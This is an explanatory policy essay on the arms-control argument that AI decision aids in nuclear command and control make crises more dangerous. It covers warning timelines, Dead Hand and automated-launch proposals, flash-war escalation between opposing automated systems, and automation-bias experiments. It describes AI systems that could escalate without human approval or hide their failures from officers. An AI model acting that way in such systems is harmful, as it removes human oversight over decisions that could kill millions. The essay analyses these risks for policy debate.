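# The arms-control case that AI decision aids make nuclear crises more dangerous

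## Who makes the case, and what a decision aid would do in a nuclear crisis

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, communication links, command posts and procedures through which leaders learn of a nuclear attack and give orders to their forces. The United States, Russia and China are modernizing these systems and adding artificial intelligence to them. All three governments say that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The arms-control case concerns decision aids, which are programs that sort warning data, estimate what an adversary is doing or suggest responses, but leave the decision to a person.

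Arms-control advocates argue that AI decision aids would make nuclear use more likely in a crisis. They say the aids would speed up a confrontation, leaders under stress would defer to their advice, and nobody could fully explain or test that advice. The fullest version of the argument is *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023), a report for the Arms Control Association, the Washington advocacy group that publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*.

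### Crisis stability

The advocates judge decision aids by their effect on crisis stability, the condition where no nuclear-armed state in a crisis has reason to use nuclear weapons first. Klare calls it "strategic stability" and concedes that the term has no accepted formal definition. The idea is that each side expects a nuclear first strike to bring devastating retaliation, so each holds back, even while the two are fighting with conventional weapons.

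That restraint can fail when a state fears losing its weapons before it can fire them, which gives it a reason to fire early. It can also fail when a state wrongly believes it is already under attack and fires first, thinking it is retaliating. Decision aids mostly affect the second risk, because they help produce the information a leader uses to judge what is happening. This is a problem of error more than of incentive, but Klare uses "strategic stability" to cover both. His preface equates threats to it with the risk of accidental, unintended or premature nuclear use.

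*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines stability as the absence of any rational incentive to escalate. It warns that new tools may affect decision-makers' psychology so much that we can no longer assume they are rational, but it also says adversaries might use those tools to restore the balance. Much therefore depends on what a given decision aid does and where in the decision chain it is used.

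### From the sensor to the launch order

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* gives a fairly detailed public description of the American chain. The chain begins with warning satellites that detect missile launches, large fixed ground radars that track incoming missiles, and a separate system that detects nuclear detonations.

Officers at command posts next work out whether the signals are real and what kind of attack they indicate. These posts include the National Military Command Center and the operations center of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Airborne and mobile posts stand ready to take over. The officers then bring the president and senior advisers into a conference, where the president hears the assessment and the available responses and decides what to do. Satellites, ground transmitters and relay aircraft carry the order to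 missile launch centers, submarines and bombers.

While officers assess the warning, a decision aid might combine radar and satellite data with intelligence on troop movements and estimate whether an attack is coming. In the conference, it might offer what Klare, following the Congressional Research Service, describes as a menu of possible countermoves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) adds that AI could matter in adaptive targeting, which means revising the list of targets as a conflict unfolds.

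Armies already use software of this kind in conventional war. Israel's "Gospel" system processes battlefield data and produces tactical recommendations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025).

Klare worries most about how machines could shape a president's decision before the president makes it. He writes that humans may keep the final authority to launch while machines do most of the work of interpreting enemy moves and narrowing the choice of responses. A leader would still make a real decision, but only among options that other people or machines had already selected.

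New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out, however, that a president with only minutes to decide can hardly ask for a new option today, such as one that spares certain targets. An aid that could immediately estimate the military effect and civilian harm of such an option might let the president decide with more care. This is a serious reply about the very step that worries Klare, but it assumes that the aid's estimates are sound and that the president would use the time gained to think.

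### Automatic launch is a different proposal

Public discussion often confuses decision aids with machines that launch on their own. The closest real precedent for such a machine is Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand". Soviet leaders ordered it because they feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could respond. According to Klare, the system was designed to alert launch officers if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and received no signals from Moscow. Those officers already had authority to retaliate without further instructions. Klare cites Russian media reports that Perimeter still operates and uses some form of AI.

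Even in this account, Perimeter kept people at the end of the chain, but it took the national leadership out of the decision and left junior officers to act on a machine's finding. A decision aid leaves the decision with the leader and changes what the leader knows. The two need different safeguards, and a promise never to build a Dead Hand would not restrict decision aids.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed, on the website *War on the Rocks*, that the United States build an AI-based system with predetermined responses that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself. More recently, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The Pentagon, however, has disowned automatic launch. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in November 2024 that his headquarters had no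 "WOPR", the computer that controls American missiles in the film *WarGames*, and never would, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* reported. Klare agrees that no Pentagon plan resembles WOPR, but he objects to the "building blocks" of a highly automated system in which the human role gradually shrinks.

### Klare's report and Shanahan's answer

Klare taught peace and world security studies at five Massachusetts colleges from 1985 to 2018 and then joined the Association as a senior visiting fellow. The six chapters of his report began as articles in *Arms Control Today* between December 2018 and December 2020. Most of the report is about autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. The argument about nuclear command takes up chapter 5, and chapter 6 sets out a strategy for restraint that ranges from public education to binding agreements.

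The report deliberately focuses on the "likely downsides" of military AI because, according to its preface, officials and the press have dwelt on the benefits. Chapter 5 does present the case for AI before criticizing it. Proponents argue that commanders face too much information and too little time, and that AI can help with both.

Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, the article behind the chapter, listed among the claimed benefits of AI that it could tell false warnings of attack from genuine ones. The corresponding sentence in the 2023 text leaves this out and mentions only picking out enemy moves that need an immediate response. The omitted benefit is the one that matters most for crisis stability.

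Klare opens with a September 2019 conference at Georgetown University, where he asked Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whether he had doubts about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan said he was as strong a supporter of military AI as one could find, but nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause". He said the technology was immature and the military would need a lot of time to test it. He flatly rejected Lowther and McGiffin's proposal.

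This is good evidence that unease about the technology reached the top of the Pentagon's own AI program, but weaker evidence against decision aids. Shanahan rejected automatic launch outright, but on everything else he asked for care and testing, which is compatible with building the aids slowly. He has since moved closer to the advocates' concerns. In 2025 he warned in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that spreading AI across the nuclear enterprise and the conventional systems around it may give leaders "false confidence" in their information. He also acknowledged there that experts see stabilizing effects in certain contexts, a point quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, which defends a restricted use of AI.

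### The Association's position in 2026

Daryl Kimball, the Association's executive director, restated the case in a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy in July 2026. In the speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), he argues that "unconstrained" use of AI in nuclear operations will probably raise the risk of miscalculation. He also argues that keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in every decision to use nuclear weapons, is necessary but insufficient.

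Kimball lists more dangers than Klare, including corrupted data, cyberattacks, and errors that pass between nuclear and conventional networks. Kimball also warns that if AI let one state continuously track another's missiles, submarines and aircraft, the second state might doubt that its forces would survive a first strike, and so feel pressure to fire early or build more weapons. This danger fits the strict definition of crisis stability better than any other on the list, but it would exist even without decision aids.

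Kimball's demands are more selective than the rhetoric suggests. He wants AI that assists early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, which implies that he could accept such AI on that condition. He would ban AI software for choosing nuclear targets, whether in advance or during a war. That ban would probably cover many of the aids Klare has in mind, since a menu of nuclear responses is largely a menu of targets. Kimball also wants the nuclear-armed states to build in tripwires that prevent automated escalation without human approval, and to give up postures that depend on prompt retaliation.

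In a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) added independent audits to these demands and complained that the human-in-the-loop principle has no agreed definition or means of enforcement. Both texts are position statements that assemble the case and draw recommendations from it, without offering new tests of how an aid performs.

### Allies and other voices

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by veterans of the American atomic bomb project, is best known for its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe. It has regularly published the argument. Its *Strangelove redux* (2019) answered Lowther and McGiffin's proposal with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, and raised the problem of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's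 output over their own judgment. In a February 2023 *Bulletin* essay, Peter Rautenbach argued that AI in nuclear weapons systems would still be dangerous even if people stayed in the loop. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, cites Rautenbach's essay in its recommendations.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, contributes older work on false alarms and the danger of launching promptly in response to them, but the argument about AI comes from others. The Generation's *Pumping the Breaks on Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* draws on the Union's 2015 report about past errors in command and control. In one of them, in 1995, Russian warning systems classified a Norwegian research rocket as a nuclear threat even though Russia had been notified of the launch. Such cases show that warning systems fail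 and that people sometimes catch the failure. They do not settle whether AI would make crises more dangerous, since a supporter of decision aids can cite the same false alarms as a reason to want better software.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting held with the Future of Life Institute. Experts there called for policy to limit the risks of AI in NC3 and also considered how AI tools might reduce nuclear risk.

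### What the Pentagon has announced

Official plans for decision aids go back at least to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. It lists seven initiatives for modernizing NC3, one of which is to "advance decision support technology", meaning new ways to display information and analyze data for the president and senior leaders. None of the seven is automation. Klare's 2023 report states that the Review "did identify" increased automation as an objective, but this looks like an editing error, because his 2020 article says the opposite and the sentence that follows makes sense only with the negative. The drift toward automation is therefore Klare's interpretation of where the Pentagon's plan for better decision support leads.

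He bases much of that reading on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, the Pentagon's program to link sensors and forces across all the military services. Its software is meant to condense sensor data for commanders and, later, to recommend responses. In a September 2020 test of one component, AI-powered processors interpreted the data, chose a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile.

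The Pentagon designed JADC2 mainly for conventional war, but senior officers have said it will overlap with nuclear command. Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that NC3 would "operate in significant elements of JADC2", though some nuclear parts would have to stay separate. Adm. Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2022 that the two systems must overlap "to a great extent". Klare infers that data from a conventional battle could flow automatically into nuclear warning systems and raise the level of alert. That is a reasonable inference about a shared network, but no one has shown that such a connection exists, and both officers' statements predate the current generation of AI models.

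In October 2024 Cotton addressed AI directly, saying in the text that STRATCOM published that the command was developing "human-led" decision support tools to help leaders respond to complex situations under time pressure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports that he also said AI would enhance decisions but must never make them. In remarks quoted in the magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*, he said superior AI would strengthen deterrence by allowing closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities, which the advocates see as a hazard.

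By March 2026, Strategic Command was describing AI as something it used rather than something it was developing. Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret large streams of data. Kimball quotes the statement as a sign of how far integration has gone. It may be, but Strategic Command does much more than assess missile warnings, and Correll could have been describing AI used in an intelligence archive as easily as AI used in an attack-warning display.

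Russia and China disclose less. Russia opened a national command center in 2014 that gathers information from many sources and guides senior officers on possible responses. China's missile force began automating its command system in the late 1990s, according to research by Fiona Cunningham that Klare cites. Neither fact shows how much either country relies on AI in nuclear decisions.

The American program is opaque too. After Cotton's speech, 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs* AI objected that the military had offered buzzwords instead of specifics. The Pentagon classifies many aspects of JADC2 and keeps most of the program's spending out of the published budget, so outsiders cannot tell which tools, if any, now interpret missile warnings, whether software already drafts options for the president, or how such tools have performed in exercises. Kimball's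 proposal that governments report regularly to an international group of experts would address part of this problem if those governments agreed to disclose more than they do now.

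## Speed and the time left for human judgment

Klare argues that faster missiles and cyberattacks leave leaders with less warning. Commanders who cannot keep up rely more on machines to sort data and propose responses. The machines, he says, then speed up the conflict further, so the people formally in charge have less time to doubt what their screens show. The Cold War produced many false warnings, and Klare credits a "cushion of time" with preventing a catastrophe.

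It is well established that commanders want help from machines. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI in pursuit of "better and faster decision-making". There is much less evidence that the machines themselves speed up a crisis, which is the claim that counts against decision aids.

### How much warning leaders get

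Klare writes that the existing American system gives leaders as much as 30 minutes to assess an attack by intercontinental missiles, and that some newer missiles may arrive in as little as five minutes. His five-minute figure is for a hypersonic glide vehicle, an unpowered warhead carrier that a rocket lifts and releases, traveling 2,000 miles. That figure cannot be right, because the vehicle would have to fly at 24,000 miles per hour, about 31 times the speed of sound, and Klare's table lists its fastest weapon, Russia's Avangard, at "Mach 20+". The trip would take about eight minutes at Mach 20 and about 16 at Mach 10, his figure for Russia's Kinzhal missile.

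A five-minute warning is realistic for a missile of Kinzhal's speed fired from roughly 600 miles away. The shortest warnings would therefore occur mainly in regional wars, where the targets are air bases, radars and command posts near the fighting. Hypersonic weapons shorten warning less at intercontinental range, because ordinary intercontinental warheads already travel at hypersonic speed. Glide vehicles fly lower and are harder for ground radars to track, but satellites that watch for launches should still see the rocket.

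Cyberattacks can cut off data and communications just when officers are trying to work out whether a warning is real, so the assessment takes longer even though the missile's flight time is unchanged.

### A time budget

Suppose, for illustration, that the time a leader has for judgment equals the warning time minus the time officers and machines need to process the warning.

| Warning time | Decision aid? | Processing time | Time left for judgment |
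|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | No | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Yes | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10 minutes | No | 15 minutes | None |
| 10 minutes | Yes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

In both situations the leader is better off with the aid. A leader with an aid and ten minutes of warning does have less time than one with no aid and 30 minutes, but the faster missile causes that loss, and removing the aid would make it worse. The aid can do harm through speed only if its use shortens warning by more than it shortens processing. Here it saves ten minutes of processing, so the leader would lose time only if its use pushed warning below 20 minutes or led someone to act that much earlier.

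In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) makes a similar hopeful case. AI can recognize patterns in sensor data faster than people can, so using it in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Messmer also says this gain could disappear, because an aid might report an attack that is not happening and its operators might have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. In the illustration, if officers need ten minutes to check the aid's answer, the leader again has only 15 minutes.

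Something like this has reportedly happened in conventional war. Messmer cites reports that people working with Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies targets, did not have enough time to verify its recommendations. The comparison is loose because missile warnings are much rarer than lists of battlefield targets. Still, it suggests that an army may use the time a machine saves to produce more output, without giving any of it more thought.

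### Whether the aids speed up the crisis

*Artificial Escalation*, a 2023 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presents a fictional short film of the same name by the Future of Life Institute. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have put AI throughout their nuclear command systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time, but they lose control of events. For evidence, the essay cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the White House in 2021. The commission warned that AI would probably speed up warfare "across the board" and leave less time and space for de-escalation.

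That judgment is about AI in war generally. An autonomous drone that picks its own targets may well speed up a battle, but it does not follow that software combining radar and satellite data leads to an earlier nuclear decision. AI could still shorten the time for that decision indirectly. Khan (2026), an independent analyst of South Asian security, argues that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in India or Pakistan, but that its spread through their conventional forces will shorten decision timelines and may affect nuclear choices. This is plausible, and it would make AI in conventional forces the main cause of the time pressure.

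Fear of the other side's speed may also shorten the time for human judgment. If Chinese commanders believe that American software lets the United States react within minutes, they may raise their own alert level sooner, which would leave the Americans less time. The best sign of this comes from two opponents of the arms-control position, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, whose proposal for automated launch Shanahan rejected. In the text that also appears as Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they name weaponized AI among the technologies that may leave America's command system too slow, so an adversary's AI is part of their reason for wanting the United States to use more AI.

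There is some evidence of a race toward automation, but neither Klare nor the *Bulletin* essay cites an exercise or incident in which a decision aid shortened nuclear warning time or caused a leader to act earlier. Their claim about the aids is a reasonable hypothesis, and they have rather better evidence for their claims about the weapons.

### Flash war

In a flash war, automated systems on opposing sides rapidly escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. Klare takes the idea from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre compares it to the stock-market crash of May 6, 2010, when trading algorithms drove prices down by responding to one another.

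Klare's claim that the Dow Jones index lost ten percent of its value in minutes overstates the sudden part of the fall. According to the US market regulators' report on that day, indexes were already down more than 4 percent when they dropped another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast.

In the military version, one country's software wrongly classifies an adversary's movements as signs of an imminent attack, and other computers order preparations for a retaliatory strike. The adversary's software detects those preparations, classifies them as signs of an attack too, and starts preparations of its own, which seem to confirm the first warning. The cycle can escalate to nuclear use, although each side thinks it is only defending itself.

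The comparison with trading algorithms fits decision aids poorly, because a decision aid can only recommend. The algorithms could buy and sell without human approval, and Scharre's scenario likewise requires computers that can at least raise alert levels or ready forces. A slower version of the cycle could still occur if officers on both sides kept approving the recommendations and never asked whether their own last move had provoked what they were now seeing. The danger would then come more from deference to the machine than from its speed.

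Scharre's point about interaction still holds despite this objection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that careful testing may not help much, because each side has a motive to make its system unpredictable to the other. A country can therefore test its own software thoroughly and still not know how it will behave against a rival's.

### Entanglement

Short warning is more dangerous when leaders cannot tell what kind of attack they face. James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls it entanglement when nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, communication links or sites. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, quotes Acton's view that in a war between the United States and either China or Russia, both sides could have "strong incentives" to attack such dual-use systems to weaken the enemy's conventional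 operations.

The country under attack would then lose some of its ability to detect a nuclear strike. It might not know whether the attacker wanted to blunt an air campaign or was preparing a nuclear strike, and it might fire its own nuclear weapons before losing more. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on US nuclear command systems among the non-nuclear "strategic attacks" for which a president should have nuclear options, and Klare takes this to mean that such an attack would justify a nuclear response.

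Even without AI, an attack on shared sensors leaves leaders less time to decide because it delays detection and slows processing. An AI decision aid could make matters worse if it classified strikes on shared systems as preparation for a nuclear attack. It could also help if it identified the strikes as part of a conventional campaign and alerted leaders to this. Klare doubts that software can judge intent or political context. If he is right, the aid is more likely to make matters worse.

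Kimball gives a recent example, saying that India struck nuclear-related infrastructure during its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. Matt Korda of SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by the Indian news site ThePrint (2025), partly supports this. He said that strikes on "nuclear-related military infrastructure", together with disinformation from third parties, had risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis, but he named no sites in the quoted remark. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, describe an exchange of conventionally armed missiles, drones and artillery fire, the worst direct violence between the two countries since 1999. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) cautions that disinformation still obscures what happened between May 7 and 10.

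The claim is credible but imprecise. If it is correct, it shows that a nuclear-armed state will hit targets of this kind in a conventional war, as Acton's argument predicts. The conflict also ended in a ceasefire without nuclear use, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a decision aid affected how either government interpreted the attacks.

### Others who start from the same pressure

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, accept the premise that decision time is shrinking but draw the opposite conclusion and propose automated launch. They argue that the United States designed its command system when missiles would have come from deep inside the Soviet Union, leaving time to react. Russian and Chinese modernization, they say, is now shortening the time to detect a launch, choose a response and send the order.

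The logic is clearest in the table's worst case, where ten minutes of warning and 15 of processing leave no time for judgment. If a president cannot deliberate during the attack, Lowther and McGiffin would have the deliberation happen beforehand. But a response chosen in advance cannot account for reasons to doubt the warning that emerge only on the day. There are also alternatives to automation in that case. A decision aid would recover five minutes, and a policy of waiting until after impact would remove the deadline. The shortage of time alone does not favor any of these options.

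Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, disputes the premise that time pressure leads to nuclear war. He grants that hypersonic missiles leave leaders less time to decide, but he calls "use it or lose it" a false dilemma. He argues that states in a crisis have many options besides launching a nuclear attack or suffering one, and that deliberately starting a nuclear war is the riskiest option.

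Kroenig also thinks that politics matters more than technology, because states mostly use new weapons for aims they already have. He expects the United States and its allies to use them to defend the existing order. He sees a larger danger in Russia or China gaining a military edge, attacking a vulnerable American ally and setting off a regional war that escalates. In support, he counts 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents and finds that the Soviets initiated 13 of them.

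This is a good reply to anyone who thinks faster weapons make a first strike attractive, but a weaker one to Klare, who worries mostly about leaders who believe an attack has already begun. Kroenig lists that possibility, but a count of who started past crises is little evidence of how often a warning center will be wrong. His confidence in American intentions also matters only to the extent that adversaries share it. Klare reports that Russian and Chinese leaders have worried for two decades about an American first strike backed by missile defenses, and that fear would affect how they read an ambiguous signal.

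### Remedies aimed at speed

The 2021 commission proposed that the nuclear powers discuss "automated escalation tripwires", the built-in stops that Kimball also wants. Scharre's model for these is the circuit breaker that halts trading when share prices move too far too fast. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but no one can stop two opposing armies that way. But a flash war needs two participants, so a state that installs tripwires in its own systems can interrupt the cycle of escalation even if its adversary does nothing.

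Tripwires help less with decision aids, which already wait for a person to act, and they don't give a president more time to deliberate. They would be most useful where data from a conventional battle might otherwise raise a nuclear alert level automatically.

Separating nuclear from conventional systems would deal with the confusion that makes short warning so dangerous. Acton has urged governments to do this unilaterally. American and Chinese analysts convened by the Carnegie Endowment suggested it as part of a mutual promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. According to Klare, Acton argues that such a promise would be enforceable even without formal verification, because a state that detected an intrusion could retaliate in kind.

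The main obstacle to separating nuclear from conventional systems is that shared systems are cheaper and more convenient, and the Pentagon is moving toward more overlap with Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). Separation reassures an adversary only if the adversary knows which systems are nuclear, and governments are reluctant to reveal that.

The most far-reaching remedy concerns launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, came out of the July meeting that Kimball addressed. It calls on states to "move away from" launch on warning, lower alert levels and extend decision time. It does not demand that states abandon launch on warning, and it sets no deadline.

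The declaration also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command but does not define "reckless", so it could leave room for many decision aids. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network wrote that the declaration's practical value "will depend on what follows" (quoted in Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

A change of launch posture would do more for human judgment than any change to the software. A leader who does not plan to fire before impact does not have to decide within a missile's flight time, and so has less need for a fast decision aid. The change would also protect against false alarms from any source, whether a person, a radar or an algorithm. But a government would have to accept that, if the warning is true, it may lose land-based missiles and perhaps its leaders before it responds. A state is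 likely to accept this only if it is confident that enough of its forces and chain of command would survive, and the Soviet leaders who ordered Perimeter lacked that confidence.

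## Automation bias and the limits of keeping a human in the loop

Extra minutes to decide help a leader only if someone uses them to question the warning. Arms-control advocates doubt that people will, because automation bias inclines people to accept the machine's output. If they are right, a person could take part in every nuclear decision and still not be an effective check on the machine.

### How automation bias works

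In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that automation bias produces two kinds of error. People act on wrong advice, or they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. They may also lose the habit of checking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that nobody can watch a machine passively for hours and then spot its mistake and take over.

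Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers may therefore be least likely to question an aid that has been accurate for years.

In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Humans were in the loop both times. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023) traces the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to the army's habit of relying on automatic settings.

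Distrust of machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can also cause deaths. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the finding under extreme stress. Training that taught officers only to doubt their software could also cause accidents.

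In a nuclear crisis, automation bias might do harm before the president hears anything. Suppose a decision aid combines satellite and radar data and reports that an attack is under way. Officers at the command post have minutes to accept or reject the report. If they accept it because the aid is usually right, the president hears a confident assessment from a general and may not know it rests on one piece of software. The officers could also miss a failing sensor because the aid did not flag it.

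How much anyone should trust a warning depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose an aid detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 100, an alarm is about 91 percent likely to be real. An officer who looks only at the aid's accuracy will miss this difference. Allowing for it means judging the chance of an attack from the politics of the moment, and a frightened officer may put that chance too high.

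### What Petrov's decision shows

On September 26, 1983, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center when a siren sounded and his screen flashed "launch". The system reported that the United States had fired five intercontinental missiles. It gave the alert its highest confidence level, and procedure required Petrov to report it to his superiors immediately, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

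Petrov had two reasons to doubt the warning (World Economic Forum, 2018). Technicians could not find the missiles on their radar screens or telescopes, and it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile in flight.

Klare's report for the Arms Control Association says that having time to assess false warnings prevented a catastrophe, and Petrov's case is the best-known support for this view. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, arms-control scholars have for four decades consistently taken the case as a reason to keep humans in the loop and protect the time between alert and action.

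One night is too little evidence for so general a lesson. People remember Petrov because he doubted the alarm, so his case does not show how often officers doubt alarms. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare*, a 2017 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes his decision as a guess and warns that another officer might have trusted the system. That possibility supports the advocates' fear of automation bias, but it also weakens their view of human judgment as a dependable safeguard that AI would displace.

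Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to believe him and order a launch for a war to begin. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director at the US National Security Council, says that nuclear-armed states have since worked to ensure that no one person is in Petrov's position. Involving more people is reassuring as long as they do not all rely on the same decision aid.

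The 1983 alarm came from a system without modern AI, so it is poor evidence of how a modern aid would behave. An aid that combined the satellite alert with the lack of radar contact might have identified the false alarm before Petrov did. Or it might have merged the two into a single estimate and hidden the disagreement that made him suspicious.

### What the experiments found

A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis comes closest to Petrov's problem. Its 113 participants worked through five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds for each. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk estimate that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

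In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look especially alarming, but the aid estimated a 67 percent chance of a launch and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No aid | 8.8% |
| Aid that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| Aid that had made an obvious mistake earlier | 9.1% |

This is direct but limited evidence that a machine's good record can lead people to disregard what they see for themselves. With 113 people in three groups, the result depends on roughly a dozen launches in one group and three or four in each of the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human analyst, so participants may have deferred to the machine as they would to any credible adviser. They also had to decide whether to start a nuclear war based on a forecast, whereas Petrov had to decide whether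 to believe a report of missiles already in flight.

The bias could be weaker in a real crisis, because officers would have far more at stake and leaders may be more reluctant than survey participants to use nuclear weapons. It could also be stronger, because officers would be under more stress, would have more data than anyone could read, and might have years of good experience with the aid instead of four short rounds.

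Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger study on a simpler task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide within ten seconds whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants then usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

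People with a moderate background in the subject relied on the AI most. They had about a 25 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with about 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Their figures measure reliance more than error, since changing an answer was often correct. When the survey described the adviser as extensively trained and tested, participants changed their answers most often if the adviser was human.

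In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. When only the trials in which the AI was wrong are counted, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

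Military training may explain the difference, but the survey of the public took place in 2022, before chatbots became common, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed theirs. The cadets sensibly gave more weight to a better-tested adviser, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the survey described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when the survey described it as still in testing. This caution would protect a nuclear command post only if the claims about testing were accurate.

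Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. The 45 percent figure probably exaggerates distrust. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed. The researchers caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it.

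Senior officers more closely resemble the people who would advise a president. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in an imagined war with a major adversary. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. They also trusted AI more when humans kept some control and when international rules governed its use. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines.

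These officers' answers about trust suggest that they would not defer blindly, but the survey did not test whether they would catch wrong advice. No study described here tested a president or a crew that assesses missile warnings, so the size of the bias in a real nuclear crisis is unknown. The most useful practical finding comes from the thesis experiment, where one visible failure of the aid brought the launch rate back to about the level of people without an aid. Training exercises in which the aid sometimes fails are an obvious and inexpensive remedy.

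### Rautenbach's case and the case for better design

In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022), Peter Rautenbach concedes to supporters of decision aids that AI could assess intelligence far faster than human analysts, without their anger, fear or prejudice, and could "drastically improve safety". But he worries that it will fail without appearing to fail.

He describes a program that consistently beat Atari video games until graduate students added one or two random pixels to the screen, and a résumé filter that Amazon abandoned because it had learned from past hiring to favor men. A warning aid could similarly learn to give too much weight to one country's routine military activity. Officers would expect a balanced assessment and receive a skewed one, so the human in the loop would be making decisions based on false information. This fits the conclusion of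 Rautenbach's 2023 *Bulletin* essay that keeping humans in the loop is not enough.

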